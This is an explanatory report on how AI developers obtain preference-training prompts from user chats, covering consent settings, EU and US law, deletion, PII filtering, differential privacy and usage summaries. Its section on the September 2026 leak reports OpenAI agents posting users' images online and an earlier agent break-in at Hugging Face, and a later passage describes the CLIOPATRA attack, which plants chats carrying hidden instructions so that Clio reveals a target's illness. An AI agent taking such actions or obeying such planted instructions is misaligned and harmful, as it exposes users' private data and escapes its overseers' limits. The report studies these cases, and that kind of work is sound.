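| Company | Does it train on consumer chats? | How a user can stop it | How long it keeps chats |
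|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opt out in settings or on a privacy portal, or use Temporary Chat | No period given in its explanation of training |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the training setting is on | Turn the setting off, or use incognito chats | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Google | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn "Keep activity" off, or use temporary chats | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off |
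| Meta | Yes | No training switch in the US policy | Decided case by case |

OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, while Anthropic's also keeps earlier chats out of future training. Google's "Keep activity" setting controls both training on users' conversations and some product features, including the connection to their Google Workspace files and email, so some people will presumably leave it on for the features alone.

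A user who has opted out can still contribute prompts by rating an answer. If a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google collects the previous 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploaded files, and may keep the data for up to three years. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic may also train its safety systems on chats flagged for review, whatever the user's setting. A team that collects ratings should therefore treat them as a separate kind of permission and tell users how much text it collects with each rating.

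Preference training usually requires people to read the prompts, and Google is the most specific of the four about this. Its reviewers, some of them from outside companies, judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, much as InstructGPT's annotators did. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside companies. It also warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Meta reserves the right to review information manually in some cases.

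OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set separate rules for businesses. Anthropic, like OpenAI, excludes its API and its business plans, including those for governments and schools. Google has separate terms for many work and school accounts. Meta's position is less clear because some companies use its AI to answer their customers, and Meta tells people who message these companies that it may use their messages to improve its AI. So a customer who asks a shop about a late delivery may supply a training prompt without having chosen to use a chatbot.

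People also put other people's information into chats. Someone who pastes in an email thread can agree to the use of their own words, but not on behalf of the others in it. Google acknowledges that it processes data about others when, for example, a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact. Meta's December 2025 policy expanded the information it collects about a user to include what other people tell its AI about them. Naidu (2025) noted this change in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms.

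Agents worsen this problem because they read users' files and inboxes. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the conversation. That protects the people named in the files, but it can leave the team with prompts like "summarize the last message from my landlord" without the message itself. Annotators can't judge answers to such a prompt unless someone writes a substitute document.

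### Anthropic's move to opt-out

Until 2025 Anthropic was the exception among these companies. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on users' chats unless Anthropic had flagged them for safety review, users had reported them through the feedback buttons, or users had otherwise opted in.

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to choose, after which they could not keep using Claude until they did. The change covered only new and resumed chats. For users who allowed training, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years.

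The company's two main reasons were that the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and that it would help later models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer retention would support model development and safety work. These are plausible reasons for collecting the data, but they don't explain why the switch should be on by default.

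Critics objected to that default. The pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button, with a smaller training switch below it that was already on. Anyone who clicked through without reading agreed to five years of retention. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out that brought Anthropic into line with other major providers, and noted concerns about users' control over their data.

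Critics argue that leaving a switch alone is poor evidence of what a person wants. A user might leave it on because they support the training, didn't notice the switch, or wanted to get back to work, and the company can't tell which from the setting. Anthropic could reply that it interrupted every existing user and required a decision, which a change buried in a policy would not have done. But a pop-up with no preset answer would also have required a decision, and its results would have shown how many people agreed.

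Under opt-in, far fewer people would probably contribute conversations, and those who did might ask for different things than everyone else, just as people who opt out may. The smaller volume matters less for preference data than for pretraining, because people can label only so many prompts. If a company has 100 million conversations a month and 1% of users agree to training, about a million conversations remain, a hundred times as many as it needs for a pool of 10,000 prompts. The difficulty would be finding out how the 1% differ from the rest.

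### Legal grounds in Europe

In the European Union, a company needs a legal ground before it does anything with personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists six grounds, three of which matter for chats:

1. **Consent.** The person agrees to a specific use. Agreement must be free, informed and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it.
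2. **Contract.** The company needs the data to provide what the person asked for.
3. **Legitimate interests.** The company has a lawful interest in using the data, needs the data to pursue it, and the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh it.

A switch that is on by default does not establish consent. The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, and its preamble excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a pre-ticked box for cookies. Contract is also a poor legal basis for training, because a company can answer a question about a recipe without training its next model on it.

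Providers that train on conversations by default therefore rely on legitimate interests. According to its notice, Google relies on contract to answer a prompt and on legitimate interests to improve its models with the chat. It relies on consent for voice and video recordings from its live mode, so it doesn't use them to improve its services until the user turns on the setting that allows this. Wheeler found that Anthropic's revised policy also cited a legitimate interest, in ensuring that AI has a positive effect on society.

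The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this ground in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model, but only if the company passes a three-step test. Applied to preference prompts, the steps look like this:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. "Making the assistant answer tax questions more accurately" would probably qualify, while "possible future uses" would not.
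2. The use must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. A team that needs 10,000 prompts will find it hard to justify keeping every conversation for years, and should consider whether hired writers could supply the more sensitive ones.
3. The company must weigh its interest against the users'. What users could reasonably expect counts here, as does the harm that could follow if the text got out.

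The third step is the hardest for chat data. Someone who asks about a rash expects the system to process the question, but may not expect an annotator to read it. The board listed measures that can weigh in the company's favor, such as masking personal data, waiting some time between collecting data and training on it, and giving people an unconditional right to opt out beforehand. Offering an opt-out therefore strengthens a company's case under legitimate interests, but users who don't opt out have not consented by doing nothing.

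Opinion 28/2024 did not analyze the GDPR's extra protection for data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, although people discuss all of these with chatbots. A legitimate interest isn't enough to use such data. The company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. A team that draws prompts from European users would be safest keeping conversations that contain such data out of the pool unless the users have explicitly agreed.

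Meta was among the first to rely on the opinion. It announced in April 2025 that it would train on European users' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI from May 27, unless they objected, as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta said that the board had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations," according to ITPro's *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data*. This overstates the opinion, which set out general tests and left national regulators to apply them to particular companies. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training, finding after a preliminary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The dispute centered on public posts, which people have already shown to others, so the ruling is weaker support for training on private chats.

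In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to expressly allow companies to develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The proposal would keep the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, so a company should confirm that it has become law, and in what form, before relying on it.

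### Italy's case against OpenAI

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the regulator saw no legal ground for collecting personal data to train the company's models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

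The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained on users' personal data before identifying an adequate legal ground, and had not told people enough about this use. It also faulted the company for failing to notify it of a data breach and for lacking age checks, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, and the press reported a year later that the court had annulled it.

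Now that the fine is gone, the case gives companies little guidance on which legal ground would have been adequate. The Garante's complaint was partly about timing, however, and a team can easily avoid that problem by writing down its legal ground and balancing test before it samples any conversations. OpenAI has since set up its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator now takes the lead on the company's later conduct.

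### Rules in the United States

No general federal law requires American companies to have a legal basis for training on chats. Their main constraint is what they have promised users. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected. Anthropic avoided most of this problem by applying its training policy only to new and resumed chats.

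Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. The law does not require them to ask users before using their data. Meta's summary closely follows the law's list of items and discloses that the datasets may include names and other details that people provide when they use its AI. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company added a separate policy in January 2026 for users who connect health apps to Claude and are in states with consumer health data laws.

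Older laws may matter too. In November 2025, PolitiFact described a California lawsuit that accuses Google of turning on Gemini's access to private emails, chats and attachments by default, when users previously had to turn it on themselves. The suit relies on a 1967 state law against wiretapping and recording confidential communications without consent. It concerns access to data rather than training on it, but it challenges the same kind of default setting.

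Terms also change often, which complicates record-keeping. Anthropic's log lists seven sets of changes to its privacy policy between December 2024 and July 2026, and ConductAtlas, an automated tracker, detected another that took effect in September. A prompt collected in early 2025 was covered by different terms than one collected in 2026. The record for each prompt in a pool should therefore include the date, the user's region, the version of the terms, and whether the prompt arrived through the general setting or through feedback.

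### What deletion cannot undo

People can withdraw consent, but this affects only data that the company hasn't used yet. Suppose someone asks a chatbot on January 5 for help with a letter about a divorce. On February 1 the company samples the conversation, and annotators compare answers to it. A training run starts on February 20. The user deletes the chat on March 1, too late to keep it out of that run.

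Under Anthropic's terms, a chat that a user deletes disappears from their history immediately and from the company's storage systems within 30 days. Future training runs will leave it out, but the run that started on February 20 continues to use it, and models already trained on it do not change. Turning off the training setting has the same limits.

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly in response to each example, and millions of examples adjust the same parameters, so the model contains no separate record of a conversation to delete. The only sure way to remove one conversation's influence is to retrain the model without it, from a point before it was first used. Researchers have developed faster methods, known as machine unlearning, but these generally can't guarantee that nothing remains. One conversation's influence is usually tiny. The greater risk is unusual text, such as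 a name next to a phone number, which a model can sometimes memorize and repeat.

Preference data can spread beyond one model. The divorce letter may have influenced the reward model and, through its scores, the policy. A model may also have rewritten the prompt into several variants, and a data vendor may hold a copy. For deletion to work, the team has to label every variant and copy with the original conversation's identifier, and check for deletions and opt-outs just before each run starts. Shorter, more frequent runs would also make deletions take effect sooner.

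A company may keep conversations after users delete them, either under its own policy or because a court orders it to. Once Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, because it is no longer connected to an account. In 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted several months.

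Under Opinion 28/2024, a trained model is anonymous, and so not itself personal data, only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant. This covers extraction through both deliberate attacks and ordinary questions. If a company trained unlawfully on data that the model retains, regulators can order corrections, up to erasing the dataset or the model. Companies therefore have a strong reason to establish a legal basis before training.

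### The September 2026 image leak

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on the internet. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company found 53 cases in which agents in its internal training and testing systems sent users' images to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed. OpenAI had gotten most of the images taken down and was still working on the rest.

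The images came from users who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) described the same people as having agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Both descriptions refer to a single setting that was on by default, so many of these users may never have made a decision to agree. OpenAI's training page describes using chats to improve models, so even a careful reader would not have expected the images to be posted online. OpenAI called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data."

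*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of its safeguards. Before training, the company removes account details from conversations, then uses a version of a tool called Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI said it could not link the leaked images back to accounts. It also said the leaks happened before it added new safeguards in response to its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

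Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices, however, told Reuters that the process might not remove all personally identifiable information, and that what remained could leak while models worked with it. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters report as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Photographs are difficult to anonymize because a face or a street sign can identify someone even after every name is removed. It is unclear whether the leaked images identified anyone this way. OpenAI declined to say whether they showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them.

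Cutting the link to the account makes a leak less harmful, but if OpenAI can't tell whose images its agents posted, it can't warn those users or find their remaining images if they ask for deletion. One alternative is to keep the link in a separate, tightly restricted table that annotators and training systems can't read, and to destroy it once the data has expired. The prompts would then still be personal data under the GDPR, with all the duties that follow, but the company could honor a deletion request or notify the right people after a leak.

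## Removing personal data before anyone reads the prompts

Annotators have to read each preference prompt closely enough to judge the answers, whereas nobody reads most of the text used to train a language model. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) distinguish the risk that annotators see a user's private details from the risk that the trained model memorizes those details and repeats them to strangers. Methods that prevent memorization don't reduce the first risk, because annotators read the prompts before training starts.

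The publishers of a set of Chatbot Arena prompts tried to remove every conversation that contained personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and account numbers. Researchers who then checked about 12,000 of the prompts still found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text. In one prompt, a user had pasted in a medical report and asked for the date of service and the provider's name.

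### What annotators have seen

In August 2025, four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that users often shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some sent selfies and explicit photos. Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that the workers came through two staffing platforms, Alignerr and Outlier, and saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on other companies'.

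The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* reported that, according to documents, Meta also sometimes gave the workers a user's name, location and hobbies so that they could judge personalized answers. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but that personalization projects allow access to some personal information. Four workers' accounts aren't enough to show how common the problem was, though Meta didn't dispute that it happened. A filter that scans only the prompt would miss a profile attached to it, so a team should also check what else its annotation tool displays.

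### Three ways to find personal details

**Pattern rules** search for text with a fixed form, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. They are fast and easy to check, but they miss a phone number that someone spells out in words, and they can't find names, which have no fixed form.

**Named-entity taggers** are models that mark people, places and organizations in a sentence. Microsoft's Presidio combines a tagger with pattern rules. A tagger labels "Marie Curie" as a person but doesn't determine whether the name is private.

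**Trained classifiers** learn from labeled examples which details point to a private person, so they can mask a neighbor's name and leave Marie Curie's.

WildChat provides a test of the older methods because its conversations went through Presidio before publication. *Trust No Bot* then ran a second detector, from Microsoft's Azure service, on 5,000 of the English conversations and flagged something in more than 70% of them. That figure overstates the danger, since most of the flagged items were names of people and organizations, and many of the names appeared in fiction. But the paper also reports a real passport number and working contact details for real people.

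The second detector also made mistakes. Everything it marked as an international bank account number was something else, mostly software access tokens. The researchers kept the category because access tokens are private too. The detector marked fragments of code as web addresses.

PII turned up in tasks where one might not expect it. The detector flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, probably because people paste in whole letters and files.

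### How Privacy Filter works

Privacy Filter is a trained classifier that OpenAI was already using on training data by August 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI released a version for anyone to download. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a team doesn't have to send unfiltered prompts to another company.

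Given the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", it works as follows:

1. It reads the text in one pass, using the words on both sides of each token.
2. It scores 33 possible labels for every token. One means "not private". The other 32 combine a category with a position: the beginning, inside or end of a private passage, or a passage of one token.
3. It picks the most probable valid sequence of labels for the whole text. Suppose "3rd" looks like ordinary text on its own. Choosing each label separately could mask "12" and "St." but leave "3rd" visible. The valid sequences don't allow a passage to begin and then break off, so the model has to mask the whole address or find another consistent reading.
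4. It replaces each passage with the name of its category.

A setting in the third step controls how likely the model is to start and continue a masked passage. Raising that likelihood increases recall, the share of private text that the filter catches, while lowering it increases precision, the share of masked text that was private.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General synthetic text in several languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
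| Passwords and keys in code | 96.5% | 74.7% |
| Medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same questions, after extra training on 10% of that dataset's training examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Short English examples that name the type of detail first | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| The same kinds of detail with no other text | 58.4% | 81.6% |

In its announcement, OpenAI reports an F1 score (an average of recall and precision) of 96% on the first test. The third row is a better guide to what a team should expect on unfamiliar text. Precision in that row is low partly because the dataset counts only the questioner's own details as private.

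In a chat, a user may answer "What's your number?" with nothing but digits. The filter caught 92% of phone numbers when the text introduced them but only 32% when they stood alone (last two rows). A team should therefore run the filter on the whole conversation, even if annotators will see only one message.

OpenAI also reports that the filter can miss uncommon names, initials, regional naming customs and new password formats, and that it can mask public places or ordinary nouns when the context is unclear. On similar examples, its recall was 96% in English and 72% in Turkish. It caught only 67% of personal details when users wrote digits as words. OpenAI warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and recommends human review for medical, legal and similar text. That review still exposes some personal data to people, so a few trained employees should do it rather than a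 vendor's whole workforce.

### What a 96% filter leaves behind

Suppose 50,000 of a million prompts contain PII and the filter catches 96% of them. It cleans 48,000 prompts and leaves 2,000.

The real number could easily be higher, because a prompt is clean only if the filter catches every personal detail in it. If each prompt has three details and the filter catches each one independently 96% of the time, it cleans 0.96³, or 88.5%, of the prompts and leaves personal data in about 5,800. With one detail per prompt and the 79.5% recall from the medical and legal test, it would leave personal data in about 10,000.

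If the filter wrongly masks something in 2% of the 950,000 prompts without personal data, it damages 19,000 of them. Precision on a benchmark doesn't predict this number well, because benchmark text contains far more personal data than ordinary traffic.

Sampling the prompts before annotators see them exposes less personal data than using a slightly better filter on the full set. If the team needs only 10,000 prompts, about 500 will contain PII, and a filter that catches 96% of those will miss about 20. A second detector of a different kind can catch some of the 20, though both will often miss the same unusual names.

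### Dropping, masking or replacing

Once the filter has found a detail, the team has three choices. Take this prompt:

> Write a two-line rhyming toast for my aunt Rosa Petrakis. She turns 70 on March 9 and has lived on Quince Street since 1981.

| Choice | What the annotator reads | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Nothing | The pool loses a piece of personal writing |
| Mask | Write a two-line rhyming toast for my aunt PERSON. She turns 70 on DATE and has lived on ADDRESS since 1981. | The answers have no name to rhyme with |
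| Replace | Write a two-line rhyming toast for my aunt Lena Markou. She turns 70 on April 2 and has lived on Birch Street since 1981. | The task is the same, with different rhymes |

Dropping flagged prompts is the safest choice for the user, but it changes the mix of tasks. A team that dropped every prompt the Azure detector flagged would lose nearly half of its translation requests.

Masking keeps the prompt but can change what annotators judge. If one answer toasts "Aunt PERSON" and another invents a name, the annotator might be judging how each answer handles the placeholder. In OpenAI's example of Privacy Filter's output, the filter masks a product's launch date in a business email, although the model card limits the date category to dates that identify a private person. An annotator comparing two summaries of that email couldn't tell whether either had the right date. The filter also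 gives the sender and the recipient the same placeholder, and numbering the placeholders would distinguish them.

Replacing personal details with invented ones preserves most tasks, but the invented details have to be consistent. The new name must appear everywhere the old one did, including inside email addresses, and a new birth year must match the person's stated age. Otherwise annotators may penalize an answer for a contradiction that the team introduced. Replacement also makes the filter's misses less harmful, because a reader can't easily tell a leftover real name from the invented ones around it.

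A reasonable policy is to replace personal details by default, mask passwords and keys because their exact values rarely matter, and drop prompts whose subject is itself too private. The team should do this before the model writes its answers, or the answers will contain the original details.

### Stories that identify someone without a name

A user might write, "I'm the only midwife on an island of 900 people, and I've just finished treatment for drinking." The message has no name, address or number, but anyone on the island would know who wrote it.

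Several common facts can together be as revealing as one rare fact. No PII category covers a person's job, the fact that they have twins, or the country they moved from, but the combination can identify them. In a city of 500,000, 500 people hold a job that one person in 1,000 has. If one in 50 of them has twins, ten remain, and if one in ten of those moved from a particular country, only one is left.

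Language models make this kind of search easy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes a system that extracts identifying features from a person's writing, searches for likely matches and reasons about the best candidates. The researchers' agent, which had internet access, identified Hacker News users and people interviewed by Anthropic's AI interviewer. Its matches were usually right, and the same work would take a human investigator hours. A curious annotator with a good chatbot could try something similar.

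A prompt can also be sensitive without identifying anyone. *Trust No Bot* found that almost 15% of the WildChat conversations included sensitive topics outside the usual PII categories, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. Sexual stories were especially hard for detectors, which flagged the names but couldn't distinguish fictional characters from real people the user knew.

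A team can have a model flag prompts like these by subject, then drop them or make them vaguer, for example by changing the island to "a small town". It can also spread each user's prompts among different annotators so that no single annotator sees them all. Text filters do not work on images, the kind of data that leaked from OpenAI in September 2026.

### Synthetic prompts with a privacy guarantee

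Annotators don't need to see real prompts if a model can write similar ones. An ordinary model trained on users' prompts might copy some of them, so Yu and colleagues trained theirs with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model.

Imagine running the same procedure twice, once on all the prompts and once with a single prompt removed. Differential privacy requires every possible result to be about as likely in one run as in the other:

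$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here *D* and *D′* are the two sets of prompts, *M* is the procedure and *S* is any set of results. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, 0.0000005 in this study. The method has four steps:

1. Train a language model on 180,000 real prompts, limiting each prompt's influence on every update and adding random noise.
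2. Have the model write a million new prompts.
3. Sort the new prompts into 1,000 groups, count how many real prompts belong nearest to each group, and add noise to the counts.
4. Choose new prompts from each group in proportion to its noisy count, so that the mix resembles real use.

Yu and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of prompts, with GPT-3.5 writing the answers. GPT-4 compared each model with one trained on FLAN's public tasks.

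| Training prompts | Win rate against the FLAN model |
|---|---|
| Real, no protection | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Real, with private training, ε = 5.94 | 60.7% |

Privacy protection lowered the synthetic prompts' scores by only one to three points. The third and fourth steps raised the win rate from 62.7% to 67.8% while increasing the privacy loss bound, ε, only from 5.94 to 5.98.

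At an ε of 2.91, the guarantee still allows a result to be up to 18 times as likely with a given prompt in the data as without it, and at 5.98, up to about 395 times. At the lower ε, an attacker who was 50% sure that a prompt was in the data could in theory become about 95% sure. Real attacks usually achieve much less than this worst case. In a separate test, models trained without this protection repeated some of their training text, while the protected models didn't.

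The guarantee also covers one prompt rather than one person, so somebody who contributed 20 prompts gets much weaker protection. Capping prompts per user also helps here. The noise affects rare tasks most. The groups averaged 180 real prompts each and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, so a group with only five real prompts could easily get a count of zero.

The study tested reinforcement learning on a small model, and the synthetic prompts worked about as well as real ones. However, it used a ready-made reward model, so it didn't test whether people's comparisons on synthetic prompts train a reward model as well as comparisons on real ones.

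*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) extends the protection to the comparisons. The method learns several simple reward models from private comparisons, with added noise. A language model then writes five answers to each of many public prompts, and the reward models are used to pick the best and worst. At an ε of 2, a model trained on this data won 56.5% of the time against the preferred answers in Anthropic's published comparisons, compared with 37.0% for a model trained privately on the real comparisons.

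Most of that gap came from the stronger model's answers. Training on the preferred answers alone had already reached 55.2%, and the comparisons added just over a point. Gao and Yang still found an advantage when they gave both methods the same prompts or the same answer writer. However, if paid annotators made the original comparisons, the method can't keep private prompts from them, because they have already read them. It suits products whose users judge the answers to their own prompts.

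### Summaries of use in place of prompts

Another approach is to learn what kinds of requests people make, then pay writers to produce examples. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this kind of analysis. One model summarizes each conversation without private details, and software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users. Another model describes each remaining group, and a last check removes descriptions that contain private information. If a team learned that many people ask Claude to run tabletop role-playing games, it could commission prompts on that theme.

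Clio sorted 94% of about 19,500 artificial chats into the right broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. However, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody could catch these mistakes by reading the chats.

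Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that gets around them. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants chats that resemble that person's. There is one fewer planted chat than the minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if the target's chat joins it. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions to reveal the target's illness in the group's description. On a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, the attack extracted the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it named one.

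Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, considers planting chats this way impractical. The *Appendix* to its report on independent research (2026) notes that the planted chats would have to survive random sampling, and that Anthropic publishes the sampling dates only afterward. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published descriptions and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't test their attack, and that outside researchers who know a study's design could time an attack. An attacker has to see the descriptions, so the risk is lower for a team that uses them only to brief its own writers.

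Google researchers built a version with a formal privacy guarantee, described in Liu, Cohen and colleagues' *Urania* (2025). The system counts how many conversations share each keyword, adds noise to the counts, and bases its final descriptions only on keywords that enough conversations share. Under the loosest privacy setting, it captured 72% of the topics that an unprotected system found. Under the strictest, it captured 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Strong privacy therefore hides the small categories that most need floors. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google used Urania on requests to create and edit images, which the company restricts more tightly than most user data.

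According to *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method, most earlier private systems count each attribute separately. Such a system could count the users who write in Hindi and the users who ask for code, but not the users who ask for code in Hindi. A team may need a quota for that kind of combination.

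## How the sources compare and how to mix them

No source of prompts is best in every respect, so most projects combine several. The table compares four of them. Adversarial writers fall under paid annotators because they differ from other paid writers mainly in their instructions.

| | Paid annotators | User traffic | Published logs | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Fair, since writers rarely need the answer | Best, for people who already use the product | Good, but mostly from unusual users in 2023 and 2024 | Weakest, since the prompts are too complete and too alike |
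| Control over topics | High, since one sentence of instruction changes them | Low, since the team can only select | Low, since the team can only select | High |
| Rare tasks | Good, if someone thinks to request them | Poor, and worst for tasks users have abandoned | Poor | Many examples but little variety |
| Cost per prompt | Highest | Low, apart from filtering and privacy work | Low | Lowest |
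| Permission | Contract with the vendor | User settings and privacy law | Publisher's license | Terms of the model's provider |

Reducing the time spent writing prompts matters less when people also judge the answers. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgments per prompt. If an annotator needs 15 minutes to write a good prompt and 10 minutes to compare two answers, writing 10,000 prompts takes 2,500 hours and comparing the answers to each one three times takes 5,000. Using prompts that nobody had to write would cut the total by only a third. It would save a much larger share in reinforcement learning, where nobody labels the answers.

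### How InstructGPT moved from annotators to customers

| Training stage | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | Annotators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

OpenAI started with prompts written by annotators because, as Ouyang and colleagues explain, customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. That model continues text, so someone who wanted a story about a wise frog might type the opening line and let the model write the rest.

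Any team without users is in the same position, and so is an established company that adds a new ability to its model. If a chatbot has never been able to edit spreadsheets, its traffic contains few spreadsheet requests, so the company will have to pay for the first few hundred.

The two kinds of prompt also differed in content. OpenAI's contractors marked 6.9% of the comparison prompts as sensitive and 7.9% as ambiguous, compared with 0.9% and 5.1% of the demonstration prompts. These figures are rough, because both sets mix the two sources and OpenAI changed its labels during the project. People who write prompts for an employer may well avoid subjects that customers raise freely, and they have less reason to leave a task unclear.

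### What the FLAN and T0 comparison shows

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, which turned more than 60 academic language datasets into instructions such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" T0 is a similar collection. OpenAI trained models on each collection, cutting T0 from 96 million examples to 1 million to roughly match FLAN's 1.2 million. It compared these models with both the finished InstructGPT and the model trained only on demonstrations.

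On prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time, each plus or minus 4 points. The two academic models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

The 78% figure overstates the effect of the prompts because InstructGPT was also trained with comparisons and reinforcement learning. The model trained only on demonstrations is a fairer comparison, and it beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time, so most of the gap existed before the extra stages. The answers also came from different sources, since annotators wrote full answers for InstructGPT while many academic datasets supply a label or a short phrase. A model that learns from short labels may respond badly to a request for a story even if its training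 prompts were varied.

The amount of data probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's reward model scored the FLAN model as it trained, and the scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. OpenAI also used these scores to pick the best version of each academic model, which should have helped those models on this test.

The test favored InstructGPT in one respect, because its training and test prompts came from the same service. The advantage could reverse on academic tests. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation, and mixing pretraining text into the training recovered only part of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that a broadly capable model would need both customer prompts and academic tasks. The experiment is good evidence that academic tasks alone are a poor substitute for real requests, but it doesn't show how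 much of the difference came from the prompts. Yu and colleagues later found a similar gap between models trained on real chat prompts and models trained on FLAN.

### How NVIDIA changed its sources

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a rare case in which one team changed its prompt sources several times and published its reasons. Before the first dataset, NVIDIA trained a model on Open Assistant, a collection that volunteers wrote. The model did poorly at rewriting, summarization, classification, extraction and closed question answering. Prompts for these tasks are long because they usually include a reference text, and *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this made them less appealing to volunteers.

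NVIDIA therefore created prompts to fill the gap. About half of the 10,459 prompts in HelpSteer came from the data vendor Scale AI, and software generated the rest from templates. NVIDIA threw out about 20% of the original batch as unsatisfactory. The remaining prompts averaged 2,492 characters, compared with 398 in Open Assistant.

NVIDIA switched to real conversations for its next dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, which the team believed covered a wide range of real uses. The average prompt length fell to 713 characters. The switch again left few prompts for summarization, extraction and closed question answering, which matter to businesses but seldom appear in ShareGPT, so NVIDIA added some of its own.

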